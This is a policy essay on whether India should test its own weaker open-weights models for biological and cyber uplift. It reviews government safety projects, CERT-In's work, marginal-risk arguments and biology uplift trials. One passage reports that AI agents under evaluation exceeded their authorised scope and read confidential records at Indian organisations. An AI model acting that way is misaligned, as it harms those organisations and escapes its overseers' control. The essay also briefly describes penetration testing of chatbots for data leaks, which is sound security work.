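The IndiaAI Mission chose eight of the 13 projects in a first round and five in a second. The first eight, which IndiaAI calls "Responsible AI" projects, covered areas such as bias, privacy, algorithm auditing and machine unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular data. Unlearning could one day remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but it would be a safeguard that itself needed testing.

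More than 400 proposals came in for the second round. Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) lists the five winners, and three of them detect deepfakes:

- Saakshya, from the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) in Jodhpur and Madras, is a system for detecting and governing deepfakes.
- AI Vishleshak, from IIT Mandi and the forensic service of the state of Himachal Pradesh, covers faked audio and video and forged signatures.
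- IIT Kharagpur is building a detector for faked voices that works in real time.

Deepfakes are a sensible priority for a country where voice-cloning models are easy to get. These projects check whether a recording or signature is genuine, but they do not test language models such as Sarvam-105B.

The fourth project does examine language models. Digital Futures Lab and Karya, two Indian organisations, are measuring gender bias in models that give agricultural advice, and they plan to release the benchmark as a public good. A model might assume, for example, that a farmer asking about a loan is a man. Such bias could harm many people, and a weapons test would not detect it.

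Anvil is the project whose name sounds most like a cyber test. Globals ITES, a company, and the Indian Institute of Information Technology in Dharwad are developing it as a "Penetration Testing & Evaluation Tool for LLM and Generative AI". Penetration testing means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and here the system is the language model. For example, a tester might try to make a bank's chatbot reveal another customer's details, and the chatbot would pass if it didn't reveal them.

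Dangerous-capability testing would check whether the model could help someone break into the bank. The result would be largely independent of how the model does on a penetration test. A weak model with no defences would do badly on a penetration test but be of little use to an attacker, while a strong, well-defended model could do well and still be useful to one. The public description of Anvil is little more than its title, so the tool may include more than the description shows. A tool that breaks refusals automatically could also help a capability tester, but nothing in the description suggests that the developers intend Anvil for that.

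IndiaAI has also invited proposals for stress-testing tools. Its *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool* requires applicants to cover at least two of four areas: the behaviour of data and models, the resilience of systems, safety and fairness, and security and privacy. This means checking, for example, whether a system still works when users mix two languages in a sentence, when traffic surges, or when part of the system fails. The call does mention cyberattacks, but as events that an AI system must survive, like natural disasters.

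The safety part of the call covers the "detection and measurement of harmful or non-compliant outputs". A tool that did this in several Indian languages would be a useful safeguard test. It would not measure uplift, because it would count harmful answers without checking whether they were any use.

The funding is also modest. A project can receive at most ₹1 crore for one year, about a ten-thousandth of the mission's budget. IndiaAI will not provide computing resources or pay for computers, although the mission subsidises processors for model developers. The grant could be enough for a small team writing software, but it would be tight for a team that had to retrain Sarvam-105B to remove its refusals before testing it.

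None of the five second-round projects seems to measure biological or cyber uplift, and the stress-testing call doesn't seem to cover it either. This is understandable, since the themes the government announced for the second round were watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection. A team could perhaps have applied to test for dangerous capabilities under risk assessment, but no theme was specifically about such testing.

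### CERT-In's war room

CERT-In, the IT ministry's Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, probably has the most practical experience of AI and cyberattacks in the Indian government. In July 2026 Krishnan announced that it had opened an "AI war room". He said staff use sandboxes, or sealed-off computer environments, to try out AI models and look for possible vulnerabilities. The models have 60% to 70% of the capability of frontier models such as Claude Mythos, according to Aryan (2026), in *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models*. Krishnan did not say which models they were or how the percentage was measured.

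He called the exercise a "dry run". Claude Mythos is unusually good at finding unknown flaws in software, and Anthropic had restricted it to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic initially gave access to CERT-In and several other Indian agencies, but they lost it when the United States restricted foreigners' access to the model. The war room let CERT-In practise on weaker models so that it would know what to do once it regained access to Mythos.

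Reports of the war room probably describe a search for flaws in ordinary software, not tests of whether AI models are dangerous. Aryan writes of CERT-In testing models and identifying vulnerabilities, which could mean vulnerabilities in the models. But Krishnan also spoke of checking for patches as Indian companies and agencies gained access to frontier models, which makes more sense if the flaws are in ordinary software.

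Later reporting supports that reading. By November CERT-In had access to Claude Mythos again and was using it in small experiments to find software vulnerabilities, a senior official told The Indian Express (*Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*). These experiments test Indian software, not the model itself. The agency kept them small because it did not want to send large amounts of sensitive data about government systems and critical infrastructure to someone else's servers, where the model runs.

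The same worry gives CERT-In a reason to be interested in Indian models. Krishnan said that the government would have to process sensitive material on its own premises, and that the war room would help India develop models and protection without relying heavily on foreign frontier systems. An Indian model that could find flaws on a government server would avoid the problem that now limits the Mythos experiments. It would also have the ability that dangerous-capability tests are meant to detect, so the case for testing Indian models becomes stronger if this part of the plan succeeds.

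CERT-In could turn its war room into a test of this kind without much new equipment. At present, if a model finds no flaw in a piece of software, the model might be weak or the software might have no flaws. CERT-In would need to build systems with planted flaws, run Sarvam-105B or EKA-1 on them, and compare the results with those of a freely available foreign model on the same tasks. There is no public sign that it has done this.

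Its attention to foreign models is still understandable, since an agency with limited staff would naturally start with the systems that had already broken into Indian organisations. CERT-In warned in October that AI agents under evaluation had gone beyond their authorised scope and read confidential records at Indian organisations. The Quint's *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth* reports that none of the victims had noticed the intrusions, which the model providers disclosed. The Indian Express reported that the agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI.

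### CERT-In's audit guidelines

CERT-In has also written the most detailed Indian document on checking AI systems. Its 107-page *AI Security Auditing Guidelines*, published on 4 November 2026, sort every AI system into four tiers, from low to critical risk, which determine how thorough the audit should be. Organisations can check low-risk systems themselves. Moderate-risk systems need an independent audit every year, and critical ones also need continuous monitoring and an annual red-team exercise, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework*.

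The tier depends on eight factors, each scored from one to four. They include how serious the possible harm is, how much the system does on its own, how many people it affects and whether the damage is reversible. The Legal 500's *CERT-In’s AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026) explains that safeguards do not automatically lower a system's tier. This resembles the logic of dangerous-capability testing.

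The audits cover nine areas, including data privacy, bias, explainability, human oversight, security against attacks, and the suppliers of AI components. None is specifically about biological or cyber uplift. The guidelines cover open-weights models and systems that an organisation in India develops itself, so an auditor reviewing how Sarvam manages the risks of its models could in theory ask about dangerous capabilities. But nothing in The Legal 500's account suggests that an auditor would have to.

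Auditors will mostly look at an AI system in a particular use. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on Sarvam-105B, the auditor should find out whether the assistant leaks account details or takes unapproved actions. The audit would not cover what a criminal could do with a private copy of the same model, and that copy would not get an audit of its own.

It is also unclear how many audits will take place. The guidelines cite no legal basis, start date or penalty, and The Quint argues that they bind the auditors on CERT-In's approved list more than the companies that build AI. It also points to the precedent of CERT-In's 2022 rule requiring organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours. In early 2023, official replies to information requests showed that only 15 organisations had met that deadline.

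In *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms*, Aryan quotes CERT-In as saying that effective assurance requires "technical testing" along with accountability, monitoring and human oversight. An auditor who accepted this principle would have some grounds for asking a developer to test a model's capabilities, especially if a customer planned to let the model run code.

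### Has India produced a safety benchmark?

At the October event where Shrivastava spoke, Mayank Vatsa, an AI professor at IIT Jodhpur, said that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date" and that none of the scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India, Ayush reports.

The first claim is too strong if taken literally. Indian researchers built the fairness test Indic-Bias, and the government treats bias as part of safe and trusted AI. The benchmark from Digital Futures Lab and Karya would be another example once finished. MILU supports the government's case less because it measures knowledge of Indian subjects.

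Vatsa seems to be right if safety means dangerous capabilities. None of these benchmarks measures whether a model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and the 13 government projects seem unlikely to measure this either. Refusal tests come closer. Some cover Indian languages, but the joint exercise that included Telugu was led from Singapore.

His second claim, about independence, also has some merit. Sarvam AI developed its Indian-language benchmark itself, so Indian developers do not use only foreign tests. But it used Gemini 3 to judge the answers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to write reference answers for judging how useful they were. India is therefore still relying on two foreign companies to evaluate models it builds to reduce that kind of dependence. Using a stronger model as a judge is common practice, and finding human experts in 22 languages would have been expensive.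 On a safety benchmark, though, a foreign model might miss an insult or threat that an Indian reader would recognise.

Government funding does little to encourage new benchmarks either. The stress-testing call excludes "one-off benchmarks lacking reusability" and academic proposals that do not lead to usable software. This is reasonable for a programme meant to produce practical tools, but testing programmes often start with a set of well-chosen questions. Chaudhuri says that work on "India-first benchmarks" is under way, but he thinks a benchmark is only as useful as the institution that can test models against it.

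The lack of an Indian benchmark is probably the smaller problem for dangerous-capability testing. The facts about a pathogen are the same in Hindi and English, and Sarvam-105B answers in both. India could start with the question sets and cyber tasks that foreign researchers have built, run them in English, and translate a sample to see whether the results change. It would still need people with the authority to run the tests and a plan for responding to bad results.

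## Why might a model behind the frontier not need testing?

The main argument against testing a model such as Sarvam-105B is that anyone who wanted to misuse it could misuse something better instead. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Stronger models are already freely available.
2. A person who wanted to do serious harm would use the strongest model they could get.
3. A weaker model therefore adds almost nothing to the danger.
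4. Testing takes money and expert time, both of which are scarce, so testing the weaker model wastes them.

If the first two claims hold for every field and every attacker, the third more or less follows. The fourth also assumes that a test is useful only for deciding whether to release a model.

### The marginal-risk framework

The argument rests on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a six-step procedure for judging open-weights models, based on how computer-security specialists analyse threats. They point out that a language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. Two researchers can therefore disagree about the same model because only one of them compared it with what was already available.

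The table applies their six steps to one threat, an amateur who uses Sarvam-105B to break into a company's network.

| Step | What the assessor works out | Sarvam-105B and the amateur |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would do what, and with what resources | One person with a laptop and little money |
| Existing risk | How serious the threat is without the model | Free security tools and stronger open models already help attackers |
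| Existing defences | What already stops such attacks | Software updates, layers of protection, CERT-In's warnings |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What the model adds | No direct measurement; a 1.5% score on hard command-line tasks suggests little, for the March weights |
| Ease of defence | Whether defenders can adapt | Defenders can use the same or better models to find flaws first |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the answer depends on | That a model weak in general is weak at attacks, and that the amateur could get a better one |

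Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. In their own analysis of two cases, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because users could retrain an open image model on pictures of a particular person, and many of these models ran on a phone or laptop.

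The image case counts against exempting weak models as a class, because people could do the damage with whichever models were most convenient for it, even if those weren't the best in the world.

The judgement about software flaws is also from February 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for such flaws. Open models have improved a great deal since. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. So the marginal risk of the leading open models may no longer be low. But this strengthens the case for exempting Sarvam-105B, because an attacker can now download GLM 5.3 instead.

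Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and called for more research. They did not conclude that weak models need no testing. They also warned that their framework is an incomplete guide to release decisions because it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

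### Stronger models are easy to get in India

On 16 November 2026 Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs AI models for businesses on computers in India. Barik reports in *Why is Sarvam AI offering Chinese AI models* that, besides Sarvam-105B, the service offers GLM 5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B, all from Chinese companies. Sarvam claims to process more than 450 billion tokens a day with the DeepSeek model alone. Customers can switch between models with a single set of credentials, although some models require reserved capacity. Another Indian company, Jarvislabs, hosts some of the same models and says it charges less.

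Critics objected to Sarvam, a publicly supported Indian company, selling access to Chinese models. Aryan (2026) reported in *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission* that Krishnan, replying for the IT ministry, said this neither breached the IndiaAI Mission's principles nor misused its incentives. Krishnan also told NDTV that the government itself uses open-weights models because this keeps its data in the country. It would be odd to hold back Sarvam-105B as too dangerous while Sarvam sells access to GLM 5.3 with the ministry's approval.

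One could equally conclude that India should test GLM 5.3. A tester with enough money to test only one model would probably learn more about the danger to India by testing the strongest model that people there can easily use.

The best open models are not far behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about as far apart.

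For Sarvam-105B, the gap to the best open model matters more. A comparison with gpt-oss-120b gives a rough idea of that gap. gpt-oss-120b did much better than Sarvam-105B in Artificial Analysis's tests, but it scores 140.8 on the index, while Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scores 148.2. So when Sarvam-105B came out in March, it was probably at least about as far behind the best open model as that model was behind the closed frontier. The scores could be off by several points, but only a large error would put Sarvam-105B level with Kimi.

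### Weak overall, strong in one field

The lag varies by field. In October, Epoch AI put open models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability, compared with the four months it had found overall in May. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the lag also depended on the task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a closed model four months older, but on longer exercises it only matched one seven months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber tasks when it came out, but that it was well short of the strongest closed American models.

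If the lag can vary this much for one developer, an Indian model could be far behind the frontier in general but much closer to it in one field. Soket's EKA-1 is the obvious candidate because the company tailored it partly to cybersecurity.

A defender of the exemption could reply that EKA-1 would add risk only if it beat GLM 5.3 at something useful to an attacker, so doing better than its own general scores imply would not be enough. By the rule of thumb for training compute, EKA-1 took at most about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, while Epoch AI estimates 4.4 × 10²⁴ for GLM-4.7, an older model in the GLM series. Specialised training can make up for some of this roughly fourfold difference, but it seems unlikely to make up for all of it and another year of Chinese progress.

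This reply is probably right about EKA-1, though it relies on an estimate when a short cyber test would give an answer. It also leaves most of the exemption intact. If the concern is one model in one field, a developer or the government can test that model in that field without testing the general-purpose models.

### Would an attacker choose the strongest model?

People choose models for many reasons besides strength, including price. Sarvam charges an introductory ₹25 per million output tokens for Sarvam-105B and says the model is about 80% cheaper than Google's Gemma 4 31B, according to CIOL's *Sarvam AI Opens Token Factory to Run Global AI Models in India*.

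Sarvam-105B's lower price hardly matters to someone who only wants answers to questions, and it would not persuade someone planning a biological attack to accept worse advice. Ten million tokens of answers, more than anyone is likely to read, would cost ₹250 from Sarvam-105B and perhaps ₹1,250 from a model at five times the price, a saving of ₹1,000.

Price matters more for automated cyberattacks, in which a program may make thousands of attempts. If a stronger model cost 100 rupees per attempt and succeeded 20.5% of the time, each success would cost about 490 rupees on average. If a weaker model cost 20 rupees per attempt and succeeded 1.5% of the time, each success would cost about 1,330 rupees. These success rates are the ones GLM-4.5-Air and the March version of Sarvam-105B, respectively, achieved on hard command-line tasks. A moderate improvement, to a success rate above about 4%, would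 make the weaker model cheaper per success.

An attacker may also run a model on their own computer to avoid hosted services, where the company could notice what they are doing. Most people can't run the largest models this way, so Sarvam-30B, which runs on a MacBook Pro, looks more attractive. But Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B are about the same size and stronger. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year.

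Language could matter more, because a person who is comfortable only in Marathi may get more from a weaker model that writes it well. Some people will also use whatever assistant is already on their phone. Anyone that casual about their tools would probably never manage a serious biological attack, but they might manage a serious cyberattack, because a careless person with a working program can do a lot of damage.

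### Small steps on a rising baseline

Each new open model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. This can hide a large change, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 volunteers can complete a safe stand-in for a dangerous task with textbooks and a search engine. A government requires testing only if a new model is likely to raise that number by more than three over the best free tool. Eight developers then release models one after another, and each model adds exactly three. By the end, 34 volunteers succeed, and no developer has had to test its model. If the government had instead compared every model with textbooks and a search engine, and required testing for any model likely to add more than ten successes, the fourth model would have needed testing.

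This is a serious objection to marginal risk as a general rule, but it applies to models in the lead. A model that is truly behind does not raise the baseline. If the best free model already enables 34 volunteers to succeed and an Indian model would enable only 20, the baseline stays at 34, no matter how many similar models are released.

That reply has two difficulties. First, someone has to know both numbers, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. It also cautions that a comparison on the day of release cannot determine how much harm may follow, partly because users may train the model further. Second, there is more than one baseline. An Indian release could well be the leader among models that run on a laptop and write fluent Marathi, and a series of such releases could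 add up in the way the example describes.

A related objection is that calling a model "behind the frontier" is a claim that depends on measurements. Independent scores support that claim for the March version of Sarvam-105B, but there are none yet for the November weights. A company that skipped testing in March because its model was weak cannot give the same reason in November without new evidence.

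Defenders of an exemption can answer that confirming a model is behind the frontier takes very little work. When the gap is wide, a few ordinary benchmarks will show it, and nobody needs to recruit volunteers for a laboratory trial. That seems right, but they then concede that somebody should measure the model before exempting it, preferably on questions about biology and cyberattacks.

### How existing rules treat weaker models

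OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, mostly avoids a rising baseline by comparing new models with the tools available at a fixed date. A model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. Under this definition, OpenAI cannot use a rival's recent release of a similar model as grounds for calling its own model harmless.

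Another clause, headed "Marginal risk", lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires of itself if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it came out.

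However, the clause relaxes safeguards and does not mention testing. The policy covers new deployments if they have a "plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous level, which would give a developer a stronger argument for leaving Sarvam-105B untested. But someone still has to judge what is plausible, and OpenAI lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that can bring the model back within scope.

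This wording may not last. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the policy its foundation for managing the most serious risks, but in August the company said it was rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, uses comparisons more directly. Its safety chapter covers only models that pose "systemic risk", and the experts who led the drafting said they expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies. It therefore excludes most weaker models. For those it does cover, the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* has two relevant exemptions.

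Under the simpler one, a developer need not follow the chapter's rules for protecting a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. The marginal-risk argument is most convincing here, because few thieves would bother to steal a model worse than one they can get for free.

The other covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Their developers need not give outside evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of the risk assessment. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, says they can also skip independent evaluation before release, but must show similarity to the reference model through benchmark results and features such as the model's architecture. Developers must still evaluate their models themselves.

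The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, and the developer must know enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. Sarvam would have trouble using GLM 5.3 as a reference, because downloading the weights does not reveal how Zhipu trained the model or how it did in safety tests. A model that was on the market before the chapter came out can qualify even if nobody ever tested it for dangerous capabilities, as long as it meets the other conditions.

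OpenAI and the EU both allow lighter treatment, but the developer usually has to make a comparison first. So neither document does much to justify a developer knowing nothing about its model.

### What else could the money buy?

Even a cheap test takes money and people that India could put towards other problems. Fraud, deepfakes and biased advice already harm people there, and a project that reduces them can often show results within a year. The IndiaAI Mission's choice of safety projects reflects these priorities, with an emphasis on deepfakes and bias.

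Whether to spend money on testing or on something else depends partly on how likely a test is to prevent a major attack. As a rough calculation, suppose a test costs ₹1 crore, the most that IndiaAI offers for a stress-testing project, and that the same money spent on fraud detection would prevent losses of ₹5 crore. If a major attack would cost ₹1 lakh crore (₹1 trillion), nearly ten times the mission's budget, the test is the better investment if it has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing one.

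That looks like a low bar, but several things have to go right for a test to prevent anything:

| What has to happen | Model behind in everything | Model that may lead in one field |
|---|---|---|
| The model turns out to be dangerous | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| The developer changes it or holds it back | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| The attacker cannot find a substitute | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Someone would otherwise have used it in a major attack | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
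| All four | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 4,000 |

These probabilities are invented, and any of them could reasonably be ten times higher or lower. With these numbers, testing the ordinary model is a hundredth as likely to succeed as it needs to be, while testing the specialised one is five times as likely as it needs to be. Most of the difference comes from whether the attacker has a substitute, so the opportunity-cost argument is only as strong as the claim that the attacker can get a better model.

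Some Indian officials see cyberattacks by AI as a present danger rather than a distant one that draws attention away from fraud. But all the cases Shrivastava and CERT-In have cited involved foreign frontier models. Those cases are good reasons to repair Indian systems and study the strongest models, but weak reasons to test Sarvam-105B.

A better security argument for testing is based on how the government plans to use Indian models. Some, like EKA-1, could run on government networks with no outside connection. A dishonest employee on such a network couldn't reach GLM 5.3 and would have only what is on the machine. An Indian model could therefore add considerable danger there, even if it would add none on the open internet. The agency installing it would have reason to test it first, at least for cyber capability, however far behind the frontier it is.

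## How much biological and cyber help do models of this class give?

No published test appears to measure how much an Indian model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) compared Indian and foreign models in eight fields. They found no Indian scores on any of their four cybersecurity benchmarks or four science benchmarks, which include LAB-Bench, a benchmark covering practical biology research.

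Many foreign developers publish just as little. Of the seven foreign models in the survey, only GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had cyber scores. The survey dates from August 2026, so it does not cover EKA-1 or the November version of Sarvam-105B. Nobody seems to have published a test of either since.

Any estimate for an Indian model must therefore be inferred from foreign models of similar strength. For biology, the best comparisons are gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, because Sarvam AI reports that Sarvam-105B scores within a few points of all three on graduate-level science questions. But gpt-oss-120b did much better than Sarvam-105B in Artificial Analysis's independent tests, so its results probably overstate what Sarvam-105B can do. Sarvam-105B is behind all three on software, so older models are a better comparison for its cyber ability.

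### Biology questions that experts find hard

SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, has helped build several sets of very difficult biology questions. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers more routine work.

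Each question has between four and ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,000 with ten. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts averaged 22.2% on the virology test. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues.

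Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with the company's own open model, Beam, gives newer scores for 13 open models, including gpt-oss-120b. The table shows percentage scores for people, from Zhang and colleagues, and for models, from Reflection AI. Reflection AI used only questions without images, some of them from later versions of the tests, so the last column is only roughly comparable with the others.

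| Test | Novices with the internet only | Novices who also had language models | Experts | 13 open models, without human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 | Highest 56.4; lowest not given |
| Human pathogens | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 48.3 to 61 |
| Molecular biology | Not given | 25.3 | 32.5 | 43.2 to 59.3 |

Even the weakest of the 13 models beat the experts on pathogens and molecular biology. gpt-oss-120b was one of the 13, so it scored at least 48.3% on the pathogen questions. Sarvam-105B would more likely than not match or beat the experts on these questions, since it would have to score about 17 points below that to fall to their level. It could still do that badly, because it tends to guess when it does not know, one wrong choice loses the whole question, and Sarvam may have left specialist biology out of its training text.

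If so, that would not be unusual for a sub-frontier model in 2026. Anthropic reported that its Claude models went from below expert level on the virology test to well above it within a year. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that frontier models outperform PhD-level experts at solving laboratory problems in writing. A high score on such questions was a warning sign when only a few models could achieve it. It now does little to distinguish models, so it is more useful to ask what people can do with the answers.

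### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes without. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one coding task, either with or without language models. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

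Language models helped novices a great deal. Zhang and colleagues estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% without the models to just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times. They describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer and is therefore larger than the ratio of the accuracies.

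The participants could use o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are fairly close to Sarvam-105B on science questions, and stronger models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sarvam-105B alone would presumably have helped less, but probably still considerably more than the internet alone, since the models' advantage was so large.

Language models gave novices no such advantage on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology exercise. Novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect this made the models much less useful. If they are right, much of the help a model gives novices is in finding and understanding the right source. But this is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused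 to answer.

### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on physical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory near Boston for eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions.

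The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, textbooks and videos, but not language models. The 77 in the other group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group.

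The five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but involved only harmless materials. The first was a basic exercise in measuring liquids, and the last was a measurement exercise. The three in between (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) made up the core sequence, and the main outcome was whether participants completed all three. The researchers told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

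Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full group. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, that gap was slightly wider and statistically significant.

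Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated 1.42 times as many successes on a typical task with language models as without (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). People with language models also tended to get further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

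### What so few successes can rule out

The main result is very sensitive to chance. If two more people with language models had finished, that group would have led six to five. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the combined estimate by coincidence.) If the true success rate without models was 6.6%, the true rate with them could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 17%.

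Hong and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect, expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the sequence. Because so few people did, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, since most of the group with models failed despite eight weeks of free use. But it can't rule out a smaller effect, such as a doubling of a low success rate, which could matter if enough people were trying to cause serious harm.

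The trial also tested only part of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, some tasks were simplified, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a single project. A real attempt would be harder in all these respects. A language model might help with some of the extra work, such as planning a budget or choosing equipment, but the trial did not measure this.

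The trial used older models, so it is a poor guide to the frontier in late 2026, but it is still useful for assessing the Indian models. Participants could use o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, the two models that Sarvam chose as previous-generation comparisons for Sarvam-105B. They could also use o3 and Claude Opus 4 throughout, and GPT-5 for about the last two weeks. If all of these together did not make a clear difference, Sarvam-105B alone would probably not have made one either. The uncertainty in the trial's results also applies to this comparison, so it does not show that Sarvam-105B would have no effect.

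### Why laboratory work is harder than answering questions

Language models multiplied novices' scores on computer-based tasks in one study but hardly changed the number who completed the laboratory work in the other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

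Exam questions are easier for a model than a novice's questions because an expert has already identified the problem, described it in the right technical language and left out irrelevant details. A novice whose cells are dying may not know which of twenty details to mention. Zhang and colleagues found that even on tasks done at a computer, novices with language models often scored lower than the models did alone. On molecular biology, the novices averaged 25.3%, while the best model without human help scored 49.2%.

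Novices are also bad at noticing mistakes. In the laboratory trial, models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials. Participants who used the models placed their first orders sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the right things.

Some skills are hard to put in writing. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because a video can show how to handle equipment without contaminating it. About 60% of the people with access to models sent them images to analyse. Sarvam-105B accepts only text, so it could not have analysed those images, although people who sent more images were not noticeably more successful at growing cells.

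People with some training might gain more than novices because, according to the review, they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues did not find that participants with more biology experience benefited more, but they could check this only for growing cells, and nobody in the trial had much experience. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how much a model would help a biology graduate, who could correct some of Sarvam-105B's mistakes.

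Automation could also narrow the gap between written answers and physical work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on three tasks that combine biology with programming, including writing instructions for a laboratory robot. Every model beat the median expert on all three. In three further experiments, a real robot ran some of o4-mini's instructions and assembled the intended DNA.

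This is a worrying result for a model of o4-mini's level, but it probably does not apply to Sarvam-105B yet. The tasks depend on software skill as well as biology, and o4-mini is 23 points ahead of Sarvam-105B at repairing software. The result could apply to an Indian model that kept its knowledge of science and became much better at programming, though an attacker would also need the robot.

### A newer trial of planning

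No newer randomised trial in a physical laboratory seems to have been published. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of such work, for models more capable than Beam. It has already run a small trial of planning, with no laboratory work, in which 20 people without a scientific education spent five hours writing a laboratory plan for a dangerous biological project. Ten could use only Beam, and the other ten only Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese open model. An expert scored the plans against 14 requirements.

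Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6, but one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total. Without that person, the Kimi K3 group would have averaged about 1.1.

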